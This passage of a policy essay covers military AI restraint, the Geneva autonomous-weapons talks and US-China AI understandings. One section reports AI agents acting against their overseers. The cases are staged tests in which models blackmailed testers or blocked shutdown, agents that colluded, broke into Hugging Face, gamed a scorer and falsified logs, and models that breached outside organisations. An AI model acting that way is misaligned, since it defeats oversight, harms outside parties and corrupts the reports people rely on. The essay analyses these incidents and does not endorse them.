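The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

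METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Estimates of how quickly the task length doubles range from about three months to about seven, depending on the period. If it doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would pass 3,000 hours by October 2028, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about two months of work by then. Both projections extrapolate a trend that METR can no longer measure well. They also describe tasks that models complete only half the time, and an army would want a much more reliable tool.

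People set every task in METR's tests, so completing longer tasks is not evidence that machines set their own objectives. Longer tasks matter because an agent that works for weeks takes many more steps between human checks and has more time to drift from what its users intended.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

Until 2026, most evidence of AI systems working against people's wishes came from staged tests. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* lists several from 2025. In one, an Anthropic model tried to blackmail its creator over an affair after testers told it they would shut it down. In another, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown. Both results fit Bengio's account, in which a system tries to stay on as a step toward a given goal, but they would also fit a learned aversion to being turned off. Testers designed the scenarios to provoke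 such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including one it did not intend to release. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had planned. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

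METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discusses what the agents believed and what motivated them. Its evidence is mainly the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked and the messages they sent each other.

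The investigators found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, rather than for the answers. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

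Some of the behaviour went further than cheating on a test. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other access for the group. One agent hesitated over whether the attack was authorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

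This is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but they tried to fool the scorer. The company's own review found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

The incident is much weaker evidence that machines revise their final goals. The closest it comes is an agent taking over another agent's aim, which did not come directly from a human. But Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to the agents' belief that the group's research would be broadly useful, which makes cooperating a step toward passing the test. They also found that the agents were generally inclined to help fellow agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

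The independent investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they read largely with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from the company. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, could take weeks or months.

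Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The models may have been attacking whatever systems the faulty set-up let them reach, in which case they made mistakes in choosing targets.

In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This could mean that it pursued an unintended goal, or that it took forbidden steps toward the goal it was given.

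### The case that these were errors

*Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) criticises press coverage that dwells on what the agents wanted and leaves out the people who trained them. AI companies have spent years making agents that keep trying, take notes and divide up work, because customers dislike an agent that gives up. OpenAI's job advertisements describe its products as "persistent, proactive intelligence". On this view, OpenAI gave such agents an impossible task and they did what it had trained them to do, so the useful questions are what people rewarded and what they failed to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this view some support by reporting that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs.

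The behaviour's dependence on instructions also supports the sceptics, because a deeply held goal should not mostly disappear when the set-up changes. The same article cites an Anthropic test in which a short instruction against cheating cut the rate at which one model gamed its tasks from 52 per cent to 18. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT.

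The agents were also not very competent schemers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

The sceptical reading explains the agents' abilities better than it explains what they used them for. Persistence accounts for an agent's thousandth attempt at an impossible task, but it less easily explains why an agent would give up its own chances in order to help others. If training rewarded cheating, then the agents learned to pursue something nobody wanted, which is an unintended goal. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a tendency that appears in some settings and not in others should count as a goal.

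The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the agents' goals were dangerous even though they depended on context. Most older accounts of AI catastrophe assume a machine that secretly pursues one aim everywhere. Agents that seek rewards only in certain situations look less frightening, but many copies of a model may all go wrong together when they meet the same situation. Armies would have particular reason to worry, because war puts agents in unfamiliar situations and gives them tasks that may be impossible.

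### What an opponent would see

Whether an AI agent acted in error or on a goal of its own might not matter to a military opponent, who could not tell which it was. Suppose an army told an agent to map one computer network, and the agent broke into a rival's missile-warning system to finish the job. The rival would find the intrusion but would not know whether a commander had ordered it, the agent had misread its orders, or training had left the agent with some other aim.

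The Hugging Face case suggests how hard this would be to sort out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an early account, described a "nation-state level attack" by an AI looking for the answer key. A Platformer journalist who had followed the story closely also had the motive wrong until the investigators published their findings in late August. OpenAI had the agents' logs but did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Even the logs were not fully reliable, since agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined. The falsifications they noticed were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

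A rival government would have no logs and perhaps only hours to decide how to respond. The state that owned the agent could say the intrusion was an accident, but a state that had ordered it could say the same. Proving it was an accident would be hard without revealing how the state's military AI worked.

This reply to the sceptics is persuasive about the first hours of a crisis, but governments already find foreign hackers in their networks regularly, often without knowing who sent them, and seldom treat it as an act of war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could trigger a war. The difference between an error and a goal also matters to the state that owns the agent, because clearer orders may be enough if the agent misunderstood its orders, while a goal left by training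 may require new training.

### The forecast with under two years left

By December 2026, the forecast had 22 months left. If setting objectives means choosing steps or targets, the forecast had come true before Kissinger and Allison reported it. Planning software had chosen its own steps for decades, and the Harpy had selected radar targets since the 1990s.

If "setting their own objectives" means pursuing goals that nobody intended, the forecast has partly come true, and early. The boat-racing agent did this in a simple form about ten years ago. By July 2026, agents were doing it for days at a time, in large groups and against a real company. Ngo and colleagues feared that a system would hold such a goal steadily across different situations, but this remains unproven.

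No public evidence shows a machine adopting or revising its final goals. This could happen by October 2028 if Clark is right about how soon AI will build its own successors. But people would also have to let the machine decide what its successor is for, or fail to notice that it had decided. "Likely" therefore looks too strong for this meaning, which is probably the one Kissinger and Allison intended. It is still too early to call the forecast wrong.

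The case for early restraint, whether based on lock-in or on control, does not depend on the forecast that machines will set their own objectives. Bengio's scenario begins with a human's instructions, and the Hugging Face agents broke into a company's servers in July to pass a test. Both give armed forces a reason to limit what AI agents can access without approval. But limits on armed forces would not have prevented that attack, because it happened during a private company's tests.

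The forecast affects how absolute the demand for early restraint can be. As long as machines only make errors or pursue high scores, their owners can retrain them or turn them off, so agreeing on restraint late would be difficult but possible. A machine that had chosen its own final goals and could defend them might not let its owners do either, so restraint would have to come first. Kissinger and Allison's claim that restraints "need" to come before machines set their own objectives is therefore strongest if that means choosing final goals, the only meaning that nobody has yet observed.

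## The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

An autonomous weapon keeps the objective people gave it, so governments can limit it without first settling whether machines will ever choose their own goals. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2013, ten years before Kissinger and Allison called for early restraint, and no other attempt to limit military AI in advance has lasted as long. Many supporters share Kissinger and Allison's argument for agreeing on restraints before AI is built into national security. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states in November 2026 to act "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

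The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The convention covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its limits are in separate protocols, for example on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be another protocol.

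### From informal meetings to agreed elements

In 2013 the CCW's members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the members set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts.

Russia told the group in 2017 that there was no point in discussing these weapons without working prototypes, according to Reflex's *Rusko zákaz OSN nezajímá*. It conceded that states had banned undeveloped weapons before, but called this class too broad and too poorly understood. By September 2026, a Russian delegate said his government already saw big advantages in such weapons. This shift from calling limits premature to calling the weapons useful is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, though Russia may also have opposed limits all along and used whichever argument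 was available.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which are not binding and do not ban anything. They affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In 2018, 26 of the 88 countries at the talks opposed autonomous weapons, according to saint-petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*, which relays the newspaper Kommersant. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reported that 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument in December 2021. By May 2025, more than 120 countries wanted to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). The three counts measure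 slightly different things. Opposition changed much less. Russia, the United States and Israel were against a ban in 2018, and Russia and the United States were still among the doubters in 2021, along with India.

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the one in December 2021 agreed only to keep talking. In November 2023 the members gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. Both camps could accept this wording because an instrument can be a treaty or a mere declaration. Members wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. The group finished on 4 September 2026.

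In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, and delegations gave their views. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the exchange. The group had agreed for the first time on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon. It had also agreed that using one lawfully requires "control and human judgment", and had listed measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

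The group had removed much from the text in the last week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental last-minute changes to a text three years in the making. Brazil, Ireland and Norway said the group had dropped requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that people be able to trace how they were used. Norway also regretted the loss of a rule requiring a human to authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets. That rule would have addressed part of Kissinger and Allison's worry about machines that set their own objectives.

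### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people directly. Rules for the rest could restrict what types of target they attack, where they operate and for how long. Under this scheme an army could send a loitering munition against radars in a limited area away from civilians, but could not release a drone that recognises soldiers by their body heat and attacks them.

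Some states would ban only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Those weapons are already illegal, so this ban would add little. The difference between this version of the two-tier approach and the other matters more than the label they share. Delegations also disagreed on whether the September text contained the approach, with France and Spain saying that it did and Cuba regretting that it had gone.

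### How one state can stop a mandate

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. The expert group needs a mandate to meet, and the mandate defines whether it may discuss, formulate or negotiate. Members adopt the mandate, the group adopts its report, and a conference of members then decides what to do with the report, all by consensus. A state can object at any of these points, or to the agenda before anyone discusses the substance.

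Objectors also have the stronger bargaining position. If the members fail to agree on a mandate, the talks lapse, which hurts the states that want a treaty much more than those that do not. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told journalists during the November conference that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. A state that could accept leaving without an agreement can therefore weaken the text just by threatening to object.

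This power lets a state block rules that would bind only other states. Russia could let others adopt a protocol and stay out of it, but by objecting, it keeps them from using the CCW to make rules for themselves.

### The deadline and the votes in New York

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty and set a 2026 deadline, but reports differ on what was due by then. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations. Human Rights Watch, in 2025, and the Turkish outlet Anews both reported that he wanted the treaty concluded by then. States missed the deadline under either account.

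The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show how states would line up if nobody had a veto. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold its own meeting on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. This time the United States and Israel also voted against, and China abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports. Neither resolution obliges any state to negotiate, and the second asked for more than the first, so the extra votes against it do not prove that attitudes hardened.

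### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations.

Russia had said in September that existing law was enough, that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. On the first morning of the conference, it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part. This blocked the agenda and pushed much of the week's discussion behind closed doors. Members never formally reviewed the convention, which is the purpose of such conferences.

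The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It had told the September meeting that the experts needed more sessions each year and separate subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Israel wanted the talks to stay in the CCW and stressed that the September elements did not settle what form an instrument should take. By the end of the conference, it was among the states opposing binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

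China's position is unclear. In September it said that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate everyone could accept. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Фокус's *В ООН закликають обмежити автономні дрони-вбивці* reports that arms control advocates told The New York Times in 2023 that China wanted any legal limits to be so narrow that they would have little practical effect.

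Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine uses semi-autonomous targeting at the front, so its position is evidence against the idea that a state at war will always refuse limits. But accepting talks on a protocol requires little of Ukraine, and it does not mean that it would give up a weapon while Russia kept it.

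The members reached agreement after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC had wanted one year, so the timetable is closer to its position than to that of the United States. The instrument's legal status, which matters more, remains open, as the opponents wished.

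The mandate also limits the instrument's subject. According to a second Anews article, the instrument is to cover how to apply and implement the existing law of war, alongside "other possible measures". Even a binding protocol could therefore mainly restate rules that states already have.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, though she admitted that Guterres had wanted more. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called the mandate watered down. Nakamitsu is right that the members have never before agreed to produce an instrument. But in 2028 they will again have to decide by consensus whether the instrument is binding, and the mandate does not make it harder for Russia to object.

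### Whether the existing law of war is enough

American delegates have argued that the UN should clarify existing law instead of writing new law. The law of war applies whatever weapon an army uses. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain and take feasible precautions. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks the law just as he would by shelling it. The United States also argues that autonomous weapons may be more precise than older ones, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

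The reply is that this law assumes a person judges each attack. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. To judge proportionality, a commander weighs an attack's likely civilian harm against its military value. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to do this before knowing what the attack will be. Existing law does not specify how many hours in advance, or for how large an area, a commander can make that judgment. Austria warned that each country would otherwise set its own limits.

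The United States partly conceded this point in September, when it said the group still needed time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. If government lawyers cannot settle this after more than a decade, an officer in the field has little chance of doing so. This supports the case for clearer rules, but a non-binding text could also provide them.

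The law of war lets armies kill enemy soldiers, so a ban on weapons that select and attack people on their own would be a new rule. On this question, arguing that "existing law is enough" means arguing that the law should not become stricter, which is a political preference that further legal study cannot settle.

The dispute also leaves out much of what worried Kissinger and Allison. The law of war governs how armies fight, but it does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state builds or stop two rivals from placing fast-reacting systems close together in a crisis. The proposed protocol would not cover Maven or an analyst's chatbot either, because in both cases a person is supposed to approve any attack.

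### Slow diplomacy, a bad forum or unwilling powers

Ambassador Meyer gave the simplest explanation for the November result when he told the Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow". Of the four Cold War agreements timed earlier, SALT I had the longest gap between first proposal and the opening of talks, at just under six years. The CCW's members have taken thirteen years, more than twice as long, and still avoid the word "negotiate".

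They also spent little of that time meeting. The expert group met formally for 30 days in its last three years, and the members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Some of the delay was due to real difficulty. Even describing the weapon took until September 2026, which the United States attributes partly to changing technology. But governments that urgently wanted an agreement would have met more often.

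The consensus rule explains why the mandate is weak, but not why some states oppose binding rules, since they also voted against negotiations in the General Assembly, where they had no veto. The CCW has produced an early ban before, on blinding lasers, when no major power blocked it.

However, the rule makes it hard to tell who is really opposed. One diplomat told AFP in the final days that a single delegation was actively resisting a process focused on negotiations. Meyer replied that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that others were relying on Russia to object for them. As long as Russia objects, China never has to show what it would accept. The United States has shown more of its position by voting against negotiations and proposing a non-binding text.

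The best explanation is that major powers are unwilling. Their positions have barely moved since 2018, although the technology and the number of states opposing them have changed greatly. In September the group reached consensus within days of dropping the more demanding provisions, so the text's content mattered more than the diplomats' speed.

The Geneva talks count against the advice to start early. When they began, few armies had autonomous weapons, and the Associated Press reports that the weapons are still not in widespread use. Yet the early start did not persuade the states most able to build them. This fits the history of older weapons, in which a weapon's military value predicted the outcome better than the date of the talks did. But Geneva is only one case, and supporters were asking for more than the major powers had reason to give, so it offers little evidence about whether Washington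 and Beijing would accept a narrower limit that served them both.

### A treaty made elsewhere

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. After the failed conference of 2021, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty, called for a separate process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Once governments moved the mine ban talks out of the CCW, they negotiated the treaty in fourteen months. States could also ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote a few days later.

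Such a treaty could include the ban on attacking people that the CCW will probably never adopt. It would give its members a common standard and might discourage banks, suppliers and allies from helping states outside it. Human Rights Watch adds that the Assembly lets more countries take part.

Several governments that want progress still prefer to keep the talks in the CCW. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have these weapons. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. Brazil considers the CCW the best forum, but does not want to continue there indefinitely.

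The mine ban, though encouraging, may be the wrong precedent. Mines were cheap, many small armies used them, and the major powers could manage without them. The leading developers of autonomous weapons include the states that refuse to be bound. In this respect, a treaty without them would look more like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also came out of the General Assembly and which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

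A treaty made elsewhere could do more to slow the spread of autonomous weapons to other countries, which was Trager's main concern. Slowing the spread would still be difficult near Russia, because the neighbours that left the mine ban are unlikely to renounce a newer weapon that Russia keeps.

Supporters could give the CCW until 2028 while drafting a text of their own. But CCW protocols enter into force six months after twenty states have consented to be bound, so a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 could not take effect before the middle of 2029, after Kissinger and Allison's five years have run out. If negotiations outside the CCW opened in early 2027 and went as fast as those on mines, states could sign a treaty by the spring of 2028. That would meet the deadline, but the treaty probably would not include the United States or China, the two countries whose restraint Kissinger and Allison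 asked for.

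## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China can limit their own forces without waiting for consensus in Geneva. They have discussed AI directly since November 2023, as Kissinger and Allison urged. In three years they have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents, and an unpublished understanding about military decisions.

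### Six meetings

| Meeting | What the governments reported | What it commits them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | An agreement to hold talks on AI | Hold talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views, which each side summarised separately | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | A shared statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Keep that decision from AI |
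| Beijing, May 2026 | An agreement to hold talks on AI | Hold talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Meet again by November and set up the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding on military decisions, which only the American side described, and only orally | Nothing in writing |

None of these commitments binds either government under international law, and a later president could drop them without giving notice.

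Biden and Xi met outside San Francisco less than five weeks after the Foreign Affairs essay appeared. Their officials took six months to arrange talks on AI, which were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They set no date for a second round.

The Lima statement is the most specific of the six results. War on the Rocks quotes it on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This pre-emptive restraint required both governments to give up very little, and the statement does not mention early warning or advice to leaders. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement but also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

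The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed to almost exactly the same thing in 2023. The first session under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, 28 months after Geneva, as part of trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about the AI discussions.

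According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators took over from the diplomats and science officials of the first round because trade teams meet often, which offers a stable way to keep talking. The analysis predicts that the dialogue will therefore lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. Military AI may get less attention, since neither Bessent nor He is responsible for armed forces.

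### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. A White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", the next exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), lists the same three main results.

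In its account, China also said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), the name Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI". The disagreement is harmless while each side writes its own summary, but a joint text would have to define what it covers.

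According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The memorandum could matter more for military AI than the trade officials' dialogue because it would connect the people who command the weapons. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States led in AI.

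It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. In a speech around 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described the incident channel as still being set up. There seems to be no public record of a separate session that month, with named delegations or results. The Korea Times had understood the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. If that is right, the dialogue took place on 19 November, and its only reported result is the understanding on military decisions.

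### The understanding in Shenzhen

Bessent described the understanding on CNBC the day after the meeting, and he worded it in three ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes all three:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
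- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first covers every military decision that AI makes, down to a single drone's choice of a single radar. The second covers only major actions, but would apply throughout them. The third covers only the start of a major operation.

VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and the Chinese news agency's, which says Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese version presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention armed forces or Trump's answer. It therefore does not confirm Bessent's account, but that account is believable because the two versions are compatible and China's disarmament ambassador had told a UN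 meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control.

An unwritten understanding between two presidents can still influence what they do in a crisis, but it is much less useful further down the chain of command. An American officer who wants to know what Trump agreed to can rely only on a television interview with the treasury secretary. By contrast, Hegseth's order to develop AI agents for work up to "kill chain execution" has been in writing since January.

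Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This is consistent with the understanding, because two countries can limit their own armed forces without a global rule.

### What "major" and "involved" would cover

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Depending on what they decide, the understanding could be a real limit or almost no limit at all.

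The word "involved" does not distinguish between approving a target in seconds and having time to check it. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in an hour, the rate an American official has claimed for Maven, and one commander approves them all as they arrive. He is involved in the ordinary sense of the word, but with 3.6 seconds for each target, he cannot check how old the imagery is or who else is in the building. If 100 officers shared the work, each target would get six minutes, which might be enough for a real check.

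The word "major" raises a different problem in the same campaign. A president ordered the war, so the condition on launching a major operation is met before the first strike. If a single strike does not count as major, software could carry out each one without a human, and 10,000 minor strikes would amount to a campaign run largely by machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's report that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

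An automatic cyber defence could detect an intruder in a military network, trace the attack to a foreign server and disable that server within seconds. The last person involved might be the engineer who switched the software on months earlier. If the understanding required someone to approve each counterstrike, the defence would lose the speed it was automated to achieve.

People may not know whether the counterstrike is major until it is over. The server could belong to a criminal, or to a hospital network or missile-warning system that the intruder had taken over. No one "launched" an operation either, so the third of Bessent's versions might not apply. One possible rule would let software block intruders inside its owner's network but require a person to approve any action outside it. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

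A strict reading of the understanding would require the United States to change how it approves targets and China to give up some of the speed it wants from AI. But the understanding can also be read as forbidding only a war that no human decided to start, which no government wants anyway. Both governments can publicly endorse the same words while their armed forces follow the reading that suits them.

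### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had tried to close this gap before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. They presented an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises what each proposed.

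Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. She fears the victim could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

Jiang proposed red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. He suggested a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because he worried about cases like the one above, in which one side's defensive software reacts to suspicious activity and the other side mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates.

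These proposals improve on the Shenzhen wording because they identify forbidden targets instead of relying on the word "major". Software that strikes back would have to stay out of the listed networks, and since it may be unable to identify whose network it has reached, the safe default would be to wait for a person to decide. The proposals help less with the commander and his target list. That case depends entirely on the definition Jiang asks the governments to write. Negotiators in Geneva took until 2026 to describe an autonomous weapon, though two governments should find it easier to agree than 128.

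Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that handles both AI and nuclear weapons and could take up the proposals. In Washington, that responsibility is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### Who would call, and about what

The incident channel that the presidents approved in September is broader than Jiang's military hotline and much less clearly defined. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, a cyber intrusion or a market crash could each count.

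Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave narrower answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

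Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring AI companies to report incidents, because it can only warn its rival about those it knows of. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, the White House would have had nothing to report during that week, and any assurance it gave that no American was behind the attack would have been wrong.

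The other doubt is whether anyone in Beijing would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to the Chinese system, in which officials will not speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which she says "may take days if not longer". Two automatic cyber defences could do a great deal of damage in that time. Even a slow channel could help afterwards, when governments are deciding whether to treat the damage as deliberate.

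### Lonergan's case and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks that it is more useful to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, since they are not arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

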